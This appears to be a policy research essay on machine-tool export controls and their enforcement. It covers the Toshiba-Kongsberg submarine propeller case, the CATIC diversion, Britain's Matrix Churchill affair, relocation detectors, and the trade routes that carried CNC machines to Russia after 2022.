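Norway made a similar mistake in early 1987, after the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting. The Ministry of Trade reviewed Kongsberg's applications again and found no sign of a breach. Officials now had a specific allegation, but they checked it against papers that Kongsberg had written to conceal the sale. Wicken adds that the officials were sceptical because earlier American complaints had proved unfounded and they did not expect a large state company to cheat.

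Japan's MITI first investigated in 1986 but found nothing, because Toshiba Machine's managers all told the same false story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. MITI closed the inquiry and reopened it only after an American newspaper reported the affair in March 1987. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), later declassified by the CIA, Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on 30 April and took away two roomfuls of evidence. The company soon confessed. The police had seized diaries and had weeks for questioning, and within a month they established what licensing staff had twice failed to find by asking the exporter.

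### The Norwegian police report

The Toshiba order was a small part of Kongsberg's trade with the Soviet Union. On 13 October 1987 the Norwegian police published a report on the company's sales there since 1974. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The police named Ratier-Forest in France, Innocenti in Italy, KTM in Britain, and Schiess, Dörries and Donauwerke in West Germany, as well as Toshiba Machine. Many of the machines had gone to military plants.

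The headline number needs some care. Wicken, who worked from the police report, writes that it covered 141 controllers and found that 112 of them broke CoCom's rules. His breakdown is as follows:

| Controllers sold | Number | Position under CoCom's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised, five axes, up to about 1976 | 32 | Members disagreed about whether the rules applied |
| Two axes | 29 | Allowed |
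| Three axes | 55 | Allowed with permission, which Kongsberg did not seek |
| Four axes | 7 | Not allowed |
| Computerised, for the Volgodonsk factory | 3 | Not allowed |
| Five axes, for French machines | 10 | Not allowed |
| Nine axes, for Toshiba Machine | 4 | Not allowed |

These add up to 140, one short of the police total. The police figure of 112 covers every controller except the 29 with two axes. It therefore includes the 32 early units, although the police concluded that Kongsberg could not be blamed for those. France had not thought the complete machines fell under the embargo, and CoCom settled the matter only in 1976.

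It also includes the 55 three-axis units, which Western governments commonly licensed when companies asked. Some Kongsberg employees told the police they believed they had a general permission for these units, but the police found no sign of one. The seven four-axis units reportedly went onto three-axis machines and had a fourth axis only because Kongsberg had reused old software.

In Wicken's judgment, then, only 17 of the 140 controllers gave Soviet industry something it could not have obtained legally. These were the most capable units in the group, and Kongsberg knowingly deceived the ministry about them. The Volgodonsk order also came with a repair shop that may have let Soviet technicians upgrade simpler controllers.

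### What a controller maker's order book reveals

No one could have found this pattern in a single machine builder's records. Toshiba Machine's records covered only its own eight mills, and Ratier-Forest's covered only its own sales. Each government could examine only the builders on its own territory, so France might have noticed a few French machines going to Soviet shipyards without learning that West German, Italian and British firms were also selling to the Soviet Union.

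Kongsberg sold controllers to all of these builders. A controller will not work unless its maker knows which machine it is for, how many axes it must coordinate and what software it needs. The maker's engineers often have to travel to the site to get the machine running. Its internal records therefore tend to be accurate even when its export applications are not, and they link builders in several countries to the same final customers. The records of Kongsberg, a medium-sized firm, led investigators to seven builders in five countries.

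The connection was especially strong because Soviet buyers asked for Kongsberg by name. Wicken notes that the company struggled to become a regular supplier to the big Western machine builders but won large orders whenever the final customer in the East requested its controls. When unrelated builders suddenly order controllers for machines going to the same country, the controller maker can see the pattern in its own order records long before any government does.

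But a control maker's order book includes only machines with its own controls, so Toshiba's five-axis mills would not have appeared in Kongsberg's. It also doesn't establish what the customer made with the machine. Of the countries involved, only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for cooperation in the investigation, and Japan had not allowed Norwegian police to interview several people they wanted to question. Officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed many important documents about the sales.

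Bown (2023) writes in *The Return of Export Controls* that the revelations about Kongsberg's partners eventually forced other allied governments to investigate for themselves, and that they found still more offences.

### Convictions for parts and software

In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives on charges concerning machine parts and software that the company had supplied after the original sale of the mills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could not charge them over the sale itself because Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting export offences had run out before police arrested the two men in May 1987. The court gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year, and fined the company 2 million yen, or about $15,700.

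Prosecutors probably lost their main case because the 1986 investigation failed. Toshiba Machine shipped the mills in 1983 and 1984, so all the shipments were less than three years old when Kumagai wrote his letter in December 1985. If MITI had called in the police then, prosecutors could have brought charges over at least some of the machines.

The lost charges greatly affected the size of the fine. The State Department's summary of the old Japanese law gives the maximum as one million yen or three times the value of the illegal exports, whichever was higher. The two contracts for mills were worth about $28 million, so the fine could in theory have reached $84 million.

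The case also shows why it is useful to control parts, software and service separately from machines. Exporters generally ship a machine once but support it for years. Toshiba Machine had agreed to provide spare parts and service for five years, and each delivery could be a new offence with its own time limit. Japanese prosecutors could therefore still bring charges over these deliveries after the time limit for the machine exports had expired.

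Norwegian prosecutors had an even weaker law, which made it a crime to give the ministry false information but not to break CoCom's rules as such. Police charged Green in April 1987, and by October they had charged three people. They could not charge the division's former manager, who had left by the time Green signed the application, or the new one, who did not know about the deception. The two-year time limit for export offences expired on 4 June 1987, about three months after the police had started work.

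### Sanctions on the companies

The governments' administrative penalties hurt more than the court's. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 communist countries for a year from 22 May 1987, though it later lifted the ban for China. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, or 12% of the company's exports. C. Itoh, which seems not to have known about the deception, could not export machine tools to those countries for three months. Wako Koeki, which knew all about it, received only a warning letter. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the president and chairman of its parent company.

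Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and replaced the chief executive of the parent firm. It also ended all support for equipment already delivered, which was sensible because a controller is harder to keep running without software corrections and spare parts.

The American reaction was much harsher. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, and the next day nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The parent company insisted that it had known nothing about the sale, and its own inquiry supported this. CIA analysts soon had evidence against the parent in a separate matter involving chip technology, but it was inconclusive. American companies that depended on Toshiba parts, including Apple, lobbied against the ban.

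The Reagan administration opposed it too. The State Department argued that automatically punishing allied companies would invite retaliation and make their governments less willing to cooperate. Wrubel similarly thought Washington should leave punishment to Japan and Norway, unless their penalties were clearly weaker than those an American company would face. In that case, she thought Washington should penalize only the people and firms responsible.

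Congress finally passed weakened sanctions in August 1988. Bown explains that a full ban would have deprived the American armed forces of products they needed, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The same law allowed the government to punish foreign firms for future CoCom violations and to sue them for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Bown points out that harsher penalties for breaking a rule make allies less willing to agree to it.

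### Reforms in Japan, Norway and CoCom

Japan amended its law on 4 September 1987. The amendments raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, which automatically extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. They also let the government ban an offender from exporting for up to three years instead of one, and gave MITI clear authority to restrict exports for international security. The National Academies later called the 1987 amendments the most significant in the law's history, because MITI's earlier powers had rested on economic grounds.

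Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution, prison sentences of up to five years, and liability for accomplices and for negligence. The new law would also cover services, technology and goods in transit. If it had been in force earlier, prosecutors could have pursued offences dating back to the late 1970s, and people other than the man who signed the form.

Heavier penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught, so the changes to licence review were at least as important. MITI set up a council that met every week to examine sensitive exports to communist countries, and added about ten outside technical specialists to it. It also authorised its inspectors to request reports from firms other than the exporter and the manufacturer. MITI said it would double its monitoring staff to 80, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that most people considered this inadequate.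 Norway planned to check companies' internal procedures at random, add four licensing officers, and provide its customs service with five to ten export-control experts.

These measures addressed some of what had gone wrong. A technical specialist might have looked for the TDP 70/110 in a brochure, and an inspector with wider powers could have questioned C. Itoh. Toshiba itself began to require its subsidiaries, at least 300 of them, to get its approval before selling strategic goods. According to the State Department papers, Toshiba's compliance programme was the first of its kind in Japan.

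At a special meeting in July 1987, CoCom's members agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement. According to Perle, whose description Wrubel repeats, the organisation had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. It could not punish anyone and depended entirely on national police and customs. Gregory (1987), in *Controlling the Transfer of Militarily Significant Technology*, argued that members should keep their controls up to date with technology and bring their policies closer together.

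The State Department's detailed list of reforms includes no requirement that two governments compare applications when a machine and its controller come from different countries. Members promised closer cooperation in general, but closing the gap that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had used still depended largely on goodwill.

### How much quieter did the mills make Soviet submarines?

The Pentagon argued that advanced propeller mills had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. A turning propeller makes noise mainly by creating bubbles that collapse and by cutting through the disturbed water behind the hull. Accurately cut blades of the right shape reduce both kinds of noise. American forces found Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them, and the submarines became much harder to hear in the mid-1980s, just after two sets of these mills arrived in Leningrad.

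Officials' estimates of the noise reduction ranged from tenfold to twentyfold. In the Los Angeles Times' *Norwegian Calls Soviet Arms Bid ‘a Good Deal’*, a senior American official attributed at least a tenfold reduction to the sale. Members of Congress heard that American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat into port and found it considerably quieter when it next went to sea. If true, that would be good evidence for a new propeller, since a shipyard can replace a propeller much faster than it can quieten an engine. But the story doesn't include a date or describe what else the yard had done to the boat.

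The timing fits the claim only partly. Two of the nine-axis mills were running by December 1983 and the five-axis ones by late 1984, but Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements had halved the noise every three years. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 32 over the fifteen years to 1983, before the mills could have made any difference. The Oscar and the Kilo, two of the new submarine classes of the 1980s, also appeared before the mills.

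With the same estimate, we can compare the Pentagon's claims. One official said the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development. Seven to ten years of steady progress would make a submarine about five to ten times quieter, while a twentyfold improvement would take thirteen years. The official's figure is therefore consistent with the tenfold claim but not the twentyfold one. This check is rough because the people quoted did not always say whether they meant the propeller or the whole submarine.

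The propeller was also only one source of noise. Wicken concludes from Norwegian military statements that the machinery of nuclear submarines, such as pumps and turbines, was probably louder. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, told Congress that Soviet advances in quieting, hulls and speed were "by and large not stolen or bought from the United States". He made exceptions for acoustics and for production technology, which would include propeller mills.

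French machines complicate the case further. Toshiba Machine's employees reported seeing one at the Baltic Shipyard in 1983, cutting a strongly twisted propeller of the kind suited to a quiet submarine. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Norwegian police report supports it. Kongsberg had supplied five-axis controllers for French propeller mills at that yard in the mid-1970s. A government source replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By March 1988, however, American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

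Even if the change came afterwards, it would be hard to attribute it to the Japanese mills alone. Kongsberg sold ten more five-axis controllers for French machines in the early 1980s. If any of those machines went to propeller shops, they would have started operating at about the same time as the Japanese mills.

Some naval officials blamed the same loss on espionage instead. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had led a spy ring for 17 years and pleaded guilty in 1985. Navy Secretary John Lehman said Walker's ring was responsible "in no small measure" for the Soviet Union's learning how to make quiet submarines. The mills could also have played a role. In Wrubel's account, the Soviets learned from Walker's information how easily the Americans could hear their propellers, and this led them to look for better machines.

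The most convincing argument for harm came from the director of Norway's defence research institute, who said the mills let the Soviet Union fit good propellers to its fleet much sooner. American and Norwegian experts agreed that Soviet engineers already knew what a quiet propeller should look like and could finish one by hand, as American yards still did for much of this work. But hand finishing is slow, and the Soviet Union had around 300 submarines. The Bryant grinders might have brought the same kind of benefit to bearing production, and the Bucy task force had wanted to prevent this kind of gain in lead time. Speeding up production is still a much smaller harm than giving the Soviet Union quiet submarines, which the two companies were accused of doing.

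The damage estimates are much less reliable. The Pentagon's first figure was at least $1 billion. Another estimate was $8 billion, an official quoted by Wrubel said $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years, and King's College London reports claims of up to $100 billion. These figures mostly represent what the United States would have to spend on new ways of finding submarines. Toshiba and Kongsberg are responsible for all of that spending only if Soviet submarines would otherwise have stayed noisy. The Navy did not assume they would. Wicken reports that it had spent or budgeted $15 billion for research on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987, and most of that period had passed before anyone in Washington knew about the sale.

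The people making the estimates also had other aims. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many Defense Department officials used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines and anti-submarine warfare. Perle and his allies used the affair to fight a bill that would have relaxed export controls. Toshiba and the Norwegian government had equally strong reasons to play down the damage.

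American officials were not sure which machines had made the submarine propellers. They first blamed the nine-axis mills with Kongsberg controllers. By June 1987, according to a Japanese newspaper report that Wrubel cites, they believed the yard used the five-axis mills for submarines and the larger nine-axis mills for aircraft carriers. If so, Kongsberg's controllers had little to do with the quieter submarines for which Congress wanted to punish the company.

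## Checking what happens to a machine after delivery

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg deceived their governments before the goods left port. Deception can also happen after delivery, when a buyer moves a properly licensed machine to another factory or uses it for other work. The exporting government has no police powers in the buyer's country, so it relies on visits, licence conditions, the buyer's promises, and the buyer's need for the maker's help.

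| Means of control | What it can detect or prevent | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | Nothing directly, but a false one gives grounds for a penalty | Cheap, and easy to sign dishonestly |
| Site visit | Whether the machine is where it should be, and what it is making that day | Staff time, and the host government may refuse |
| Running-time meter | How many hours the machine has worked | Daily logging, with no record of the parts made |
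| Controller password | Use by people without access | Depends on whoever holds the password |
| Service visit | What the surrounding factory does | Irregular, and the engineer's employer wants to keep the customer |
| Refusal of parts and service | Long-term use, if nobody else can repair the machine | Lost business for the maker, and a slow effect |
| Relocation detector | Use after an unapproved move | Trouble for honest owners, and no effect on a change of use |

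A buyer's promises depend on the wording of the end-use statement. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) reproduces two standard forms. In one, the buyer rules out only use for weapons of mass destruction and promises to seek agreement before sending the machine abroad. In the other, the buyer accepts civil use only and needs written consent even to resell the machine at home. Both forms also cover copies of the machine. Japan's trade ministry, METI (the successor to MITI), can add terms, and the association's *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024) gives an example that forbids making components for military goods. According to the association, these commitments last until the owner uses up or scraps the machine, which could take several decades.

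### McDonnell Douglas's sale to CATIC

In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 military transport and the Peacekeeper missile. It sold machine tools used there, which it valued at about $5 million, to the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), a state company that bought for both military and civil aviation. The two companies were already partners in Trunkliner, a programme worth about $1 billion to build 40 airliners in China. McDonnell Douglas told the US government that the machines would make parts for those airliners.

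The US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reconstructed the case in GAO's *Export Controls* (1996). The applications covered 32 machines, of which 19 needed individual licences. By the spring of 1995 they were in the following places:

| Type of machine | Licensed | Still in the US | At Nanchang | In Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis machines | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
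| Four-axis profiler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-axis mills | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Coordinate measuring machines | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hydraulic stretch press, for shaping sheet metal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

All the machines were supposed to go to a single site, the CATIC Machining Center in Beijing, which did not yet exist. The Commerce Department made no pre-licence check because there was no factory to visit. On 13 September 1994, the day before the department issued the licences, the American embassy reported that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre and might put it in another city. Pentagon officials said they never received that cable.

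Officials had other reasons for doubt. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the machines would provide more capacity than 40 airliners required. In July the press reported that China would build only 20. McDonnell Douglas assured the Pentagon in August that it had "a firm binding contract" for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle with CATIC to change the programme. It also pressed for a quick decision, saying that storage was costing it $45,000 a month, but the Air Force, which owned the site, did not charge for storage until September, and then charged about $7,500.

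Commerce argued that the risk was low. The machines were 9 to 26 years old, China could buy similar ones elsewhere, and McDonnell Douglas would have staff at the centre for at least four years. Several Pentagon offices that had first opposed the sale accepted it once the agencies had added 14 conditions. The most important were:

- CATIC had to install the machines at the centre and, until it was ready, store them all in one facility.
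- The machines could make parts only for Trunkliner and related McDonnell Douglas work, using approved part programs, with password protection where applicable.
- Each machine needed a meter, which someone had to read daily, with the logbook going to the US government every quarter.
- For two years after installation, McDonnell Douglas had to report quarterly on how CATIC was using the machines, and it could inspect them at any time.
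- A US official would visit once after installation.
- Nobody could resell or move the machines to another user without American approval.

Some officials saw the limits of this package before they approved it. A meter would record that a mill had run for nine hours, but not whether it had cut airliner ribs or missile fins. A McDonnell Douglas employee could recognise that a part did not belong to a Trunkliner aircraft, but might not know whether the part was military.

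These weaknesses did not matter in the end, because the machines were diverted before installation, when the meters, quarterly reports and official visit did not yet apply. The machines reached China between November 1994 and February 1995. On 24 March, less than five weeks after the last shipment, McDonnell Douglas carried out the inventory that the licences required. It found nine machines at two sites in the port of Tianjin and learned that six more were at the Nanchang Aircraft Company. Nanchang made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the Chinese military, as well as motorcycles, and had no role in Trunkliner.

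McDonnell Douglas reported the discovery to the US government on 4 April. When company staff visited Nanchang in August, they found the stretch press in a new building that was designed for it but had no electricity. American officials could not visit because the Chinese government objected. By then McDonnell Douglas had applied for permission to leave all six machines at Nanchang, to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. The Commerce Department refused, and the machines went to a Trunkliner factory in Shanghai instead. The last pieces of the press arrived in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery. Managers there said they already had two presses and did not plan to use a third.

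Commerce and Pentagon officials told GAO that the conditions had worked. They have a fair case, because the inventory quickly revealed the diversion, CATIC's written assurance helped the government insist that the machines be moved, and nobody used them for weapons. But the checking depended on an exporter with a billion-dollar interest in staying on good terms with the buyer. The government was also slow to act on the report. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for the four machines still in the United States and six months to open an investigation, which it did only after the Pentagon formally asked. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* (1995), on missile-related technology, had already concluded that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that such exports to China would not reach sensitive users, and Commerce and State Department officials agreed.

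### The penalties

A grand jury indicted CATIC and McDonnell Douglas in 1999. The Commerce Department's announcement counted 13 exported machines, two fewer than GAO's figures imply. The case against the Chinese side ended in May 2001, when TAL Industries, a CATIC subsidiary, pleaded no contest. According to the Commerce Department's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Sovereign Immunity* (2001), a TAL manager had certified in April 1994 that a named warehouse in Beijing would hold the stretch press until the factory was ready, which TAL knew was false. Although there was no factory to inspect, an official could have asked the warehouse whether it was expecting the press.

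TAL paid a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $1.32 million, and lost its American export privileges for ten years. CATIC and two related companies received five-year bans, which the government suspended in full on condition of good conduct.

In November 2001 McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million over Commerce Department allegations that it had made false and misleading statements about the machines' end use and end user. The department (2001) called this the maximum for the alleged violations. Boeing (2001), by then the parent company, replied that prosecutors had dropped all criminal charges and that McDonnell Douglas was liable only for what its Chinese customers had said and done. It also pointed out that McDonnell Douglas had discovered and reported the diversion itself. The three payments total $4.44 million, less than the machines were worth, and came more than six years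 after the diversion. An exporter studying the case might conclude that reporting a problem does little to reduce the fine.

### What Britain knew about Matrix Churchill's lathes

A government can also fail when it has the information it needs. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-controlled machine-tool builder in England, declared civilian uses on its licence applications. But exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes how the first exports, which Britain approved in 1987, equipped a state works at Taji to make conventional weapons such as artillery rocket shells. Later exports went to Iraq's missile and nuclear programmes. Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, investigated the affair for more than three years and published his report in February 1996.

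British intelligence identified the machines' real use early on. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) includes the Scott report's finding that intelligence of 30 November 1987 gave firm evidence that the machines in the 1987–88 licences were for munitions. In December 1988, a briefing for Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, covered Matrix Churchill lathes worth £16.5 million. It said that intelligence sources expected Iraq to make "shells and missiles" on them, according to extracts in The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers*. A motion published by the UK Parliament (1996) gives the phrase as "shells and munitions", but both versions describe military use.

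The information came from people inside the company as well as from spies abroad. Paul Henderson, one of the company's directors, was helping the intelligence agencies, and another employee wrote to the Foreign Office. The company also sent staff to Iraq to install machines, train operators and carry out repairs. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *arms exports iraq*, the Labour politician Robin Cook read out a statement from an employee who had gone to repair a machine. The employee reported armed soldiers at the gates, missile launchers around the site and spent shells on the ground. Cook was attacking the government, so he had reason to choose the most vivid account, but a repair engineer would not need intelligence training to recognise such a place.

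In 1985 the British government announced guidelines against supplying defence equipment that would significantly improve either side's ability to prolong the Iran–Iraq war. After the ceasefire of August 1988, three junior ministers agreed to apply a more liberal policy to Iraq and not to announce it. Scott concluded that they kept quiet mainly because they feared strong public opposition.

It is less clear how much each minister knew about particular licences. On the day the report came out, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, said Scott had found that the junior ministers approved the licences behind the later prosecution without seeing the relevant intelligence, through no fault of their own (Hansard, 1996). Cook replied with a passage in which Scott called the evidence of military use "so strong" that anyone who maintained the machines might be for civilian use was turning a blind eye. The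 two passages may concern different decisions. In a part of the report on other machine-tool exports, Scott also found that ministers had approved lathes for Iraq knowing the machines would be used to make shells.

More inspections in Iraq would therefore have added little. Britain needed a procedure for getting the intelligence to whoever was deciding, and ministers willing to refuse the sales. Lang said that the government had since revised its handling of intelligence, which addresses the procedure but not the ministers' willingness to refuse.

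The affair also shows how a permissive policy can make a false end-use statement hard to punish. Customs prosecuted three Matrix Churchill directors and had strong evidence that the company's executives had deceived the trade department. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark gave evidence. As trade minister, Clark had met machine-tool makers in January 1988 and, by some accounts, left them with the impression that the government would not look too closely. Scott thought Customs would never have started the prosecution if it had found and considered all the relevant documents, especially an intelligence report of October 1989.

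### Machines that stop working after a move

Even an honest first buyer may pass a machine on to someone else. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* gives the hypothetical example of a legitimate factory in Eastern Europe. A dealer with a client in Iran offers to buy the factory's new machine for 25% above the price, with no questions asked. The builder would probably never hear about the sale. The article cites Mitutoyo's 2007 penalties as a reason for builders to take the risk seriously.

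In response, the Japanese builder Mazak began installing relocation detectors on all its new machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. The detectors were meant to keep buyers barred under American or Japanese export law from obtaining the machines second-hand. Moving a machine trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak.

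A Japanese licence often rests on a promise to consult the supplier before moving or reselling the machine. An owner can break that promise without interrupting work if the machine has no detector. A detector means the new owner has to contact the maker, which can ask who has the machine and whether METI has agreed. This should make it easier for METI to approve a sale to a customer it trusts in a country with an active second-hand trade.

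Other Japanese builders use similar systems. Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines* offers a transfer-detection password to owners who register a machine's new location. The builders' association includes a warning plate about relocation detection in its general guidance, which suggests that such detection is fairly common in Japan. However, there do not appear to be public figures for the share of machines that have it.

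Honest owners bear most of the inconvenience. According to the warning plate, strong vibration can stop a machine, just as moving it can, so an owner might need the maker's help after an accident or an earthquake. The association asks owners to consult their supplier before a merger, a bankruptcy sale, scrapping, or a disaster evacuation. If each buyer has to wait for clearance, a liquidator who wants a quick sale will get less for a bankrupt workshop's machines. Mazak's American president, Brian Papke, acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors.

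There is very little public evidence on how reliable relocation detectors are. Builders do not seem to publish how often the detectors stop a machine by mistake or miss a real move, and no independent test has appeared. A licensing officer would be unwise to treat a detector as a substitute for knowing the customer.

Even a working detector is designed to respond only to movement, whereas the location checks that some people propose for AI chips would report where the chip is. The detector cannot register that a factory has switched from pump housings to shell casings without moving the machine. Unless the maker sends someone to look, it may also issue a new code to a user who lies about the move.

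### How long refusing service can stop a machine

A machine tool needs spare parts, software corrections and occasional realignment, so its maker keeps some influence over the owner after the sale. Komatsu links its repair help and parts supply to registration of the machine's owner and location. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association warns that an owner who breaks an assurance may be unable to buy new Japanese machines and may lose service on its other machines, even those it has used properly. This threat is serious for a car-parts firm with fifty Japanese machines, but not for a weapons plant that obtained all its machines through intermediaries and so has no good standing to lose.

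The effect on such a plant depends on how often its machines need something that only the maker can supply. Suppose a plant has a group of identical machines, and each has a fault of this kind once every four years on average. If every fault stops a machine permanently, half of them will have stopped after 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 years. But technicians can strip a stopped machine for parts. If each one provides enough for three repairs, only one fault in four stops a machine permanently, and half of them will have stopped after 16 × ln 2, or about 11 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a plant with several similar machines can keep running much longer than a plant with one.

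Independent repair firms weaken the maker's position further. US government experts told GAO that owners can easily upgrade machine tools with new electronics and software. Many American aerospace factories were using machines about as old as those from Columbus. American and foreign companies already offered refurbishing in China in the mid-1990s, and the Shanghai factory was considering it.

A maker can therefore probably keep a buyer from using a machine for long only in favourable cases. It has the most influence before installation is complete, when the buyer may be unable to get the machine running without its help. After that, refusing service might stop a single new high-precision machine within a few years. A factory with several machines, good technicians and access to outside repairers could keep working for a decade or more, though with more stoppages and probably a gradual loss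 of accuracy. That loss matters more for gyroscope parts than for shell casings. Makers of chip-making lithography machines have more influence because their customers need their help much more often.

A government that asks a maker to refuse service also loses a source of information about the machines, because the maker's engineers stop visiting. The Matrix Churchill employee saw the missile launchers only because his company was still repairing Iraq's machines.

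## Tracing controllers that reach Russia through other countries

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most of the countries that build the best machine tools stopped selling them to Russia. Their sanctions went well beyond the international control lists. C4ADS notes that the EU now restricts exports to Russia of most if not all CNC machine tools, so a builder cannot avoid the rules by making a machine slightly less accurate than a control limit. This makes Russia the strongest recent test of whether denying a country machine tools works, although the coalition formed slowly and never included China. Japan restricted CNC machine tools in March 2022, Taiwan tightened its controls in January 2023, and South Korea waited until 28 April 2023.

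### Russia's dependence before 2022

Russia entered the war with a weak machine-tool industry. A CIA assessment of May 1983 found Soviet CNC machines so poor that Moscow relied on "large-scale imports" of Western ones for defence production. After 1991 many domestic makers switched to simpler products or closed. By the mid-2010s, according to C4ADS, Russia imported as much as 90% of its machine tools. The government tried to revive the industry between 2010 and 2014. According to Russian statistics, output of CNC turning and machining centres rose from 147 in 2013 to 1,022 in 2021.

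Steblivskyi and Liemienov, of the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, describe an even deeper dependence in *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*. They write that the country had virtually no CNC production of its own before the invasion. This is hard to reconcile with an output of 1,022 machines, unless they count machines assembled in Russia from foreign parts as imports. Russian output may well include such machines. *Arming the Enemy*, an investigation by Polish and Ukrainian journalists (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026), reports that the German-Japanese builder DMG MORI had an assembly plant in Ulyanovsk, which the Russian state took over in February 2024.

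Russia has repeatedly banned the export of foreign machines and some parts since the invasion, which suggests that the machines became scarce there. C4ADS reads the bans as a possible sign of stockpiling.

### How C4ADS traced the machines

For a study C4ADS published in June 2024, its analyst ran two searches. The first began with Russian customs records of foreign-made machines imported after the invasion. The analyst looked up the importers' tax numbers in public procurement records to find which importers had done business with arms makers. The second began with news reports and propaganda films that showed foreign machines in weapons plants. The analyst then used trade data and leaked tax records to trace the machines back to their suppliers.

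The data mostly cover the last leg into Russia. C4ADS could rarely see how a machine had first reached Türkiye or China, and smuggled machines do not appear in customs records. The study gives little space to Chinese-made machines, although imports of these surged after the invasion. Its cases are therefore good evidence of how certain machines arrived, but they do not give a national total.

### Supply through Russian subsidiaries

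C4ADS found that some Russian subsidiaries kept receiving their foreign parent's products after the parent announced it was leaving Russia. The German firm Gühring makes drills, cutters and tool holders, which machine shops wear out in large numbers. On 24 May 2022 it said it would close its Russian branch and stop doing business with Russian companies. A week later its Moscow subsidiary, GUT, received its first shipment of Gühring products from a group of Turkish companies. C4ADS counted at least 979 such shipments by July 2023. GUT also imported directly from Gühring, and from Gühring's Chinese and South Korean subsidiaries, until October 2022.

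Some of the Turkish goods may have passed through Gühring's subsidiary in Türkiye. In May 2023, for example, Gühring sent that subsidiary five cargoes of Czech-made tool holders, drill bits and boring heads. Two days later, GUT imported five cargoes of similar goods from Gühring's Czech branch through one of the Turkish companies. The timing suggests that these may have been the same items, but the records do not show that they were. Gühring says that it no longer has any influence over GUT and that the Russian government will not let it sell the business.

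A second case involves complete machines. I Machine Technology, a Moscow importer, appears to be affiliated with the Taiwanese company I Machine Tools. The importer received at least 123 shipments from the Taiwanese company between the invasion and the end of 2023. About 35 of them arrived after Taiwan tightened its controls, and C4ADS thinks those may have been illegal.

### Supply through distributors

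Russian distributors with no foreign parent also found new suppliers. One Moscow distributor imported machines made by the Japanese builder Tsugami. Before Japan's controls, 74% of them came from a Japanese trading house. By the end of 2023, a reseller in Shenzhen and a company in the United Arab Emirates were supplying more than 80%. Some of these machines came from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary. The controls seem to have ended most of the old trade without stopping the distributor from getting machines.

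The largest case concerns DN Solutions, a South Korean builder formerly called Doosan Machine Tools. Between February 2022 and November 2023, a Hong Kong company sent at least 259 shipments of DN Solutions machines to the Moscow distributor SFT and related firms. During roughly the same period, SFT completed 192 transactions with two companies that design and make the Lancet attack drone. A Russian television report from July 2023 shows what appear to be DN Solutions machines inside the drone plant. The financial records do not show what SFT sold, so the evidence linking its shipments to the drone makers is strong but circumstantial.

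At least 126 of these shipments arrived after South Korea introduced its controls, and at least 52 of the 126 came directly from South Korea. South Korea, a coalition member, was apparently failing to stop goods at its own ports, and better cooperation from Türkiye or China would not have stopped those direct shipments.

Of the 259 shipments, 242 contained used machines, and from late October 2022 the Hong Kong company sent almost nothing else. C4ADS infers that the company was having trouble getting new ones. Relocation detectors could hinder the trade in used machines, but only on machines that have them.

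### Polish machines in Turkish hands

Later customs data show the same trade continuing. Morozova and colleagues found that machines from DMG MORI's factory in Pleszew, Poland, had gone from Türkiye to Russia at least 48 times since the invasion. One, a used lathe worth over $80,000, arrived in November 2024. The paperwork described at least some of the machines as intended for non-military purposes.

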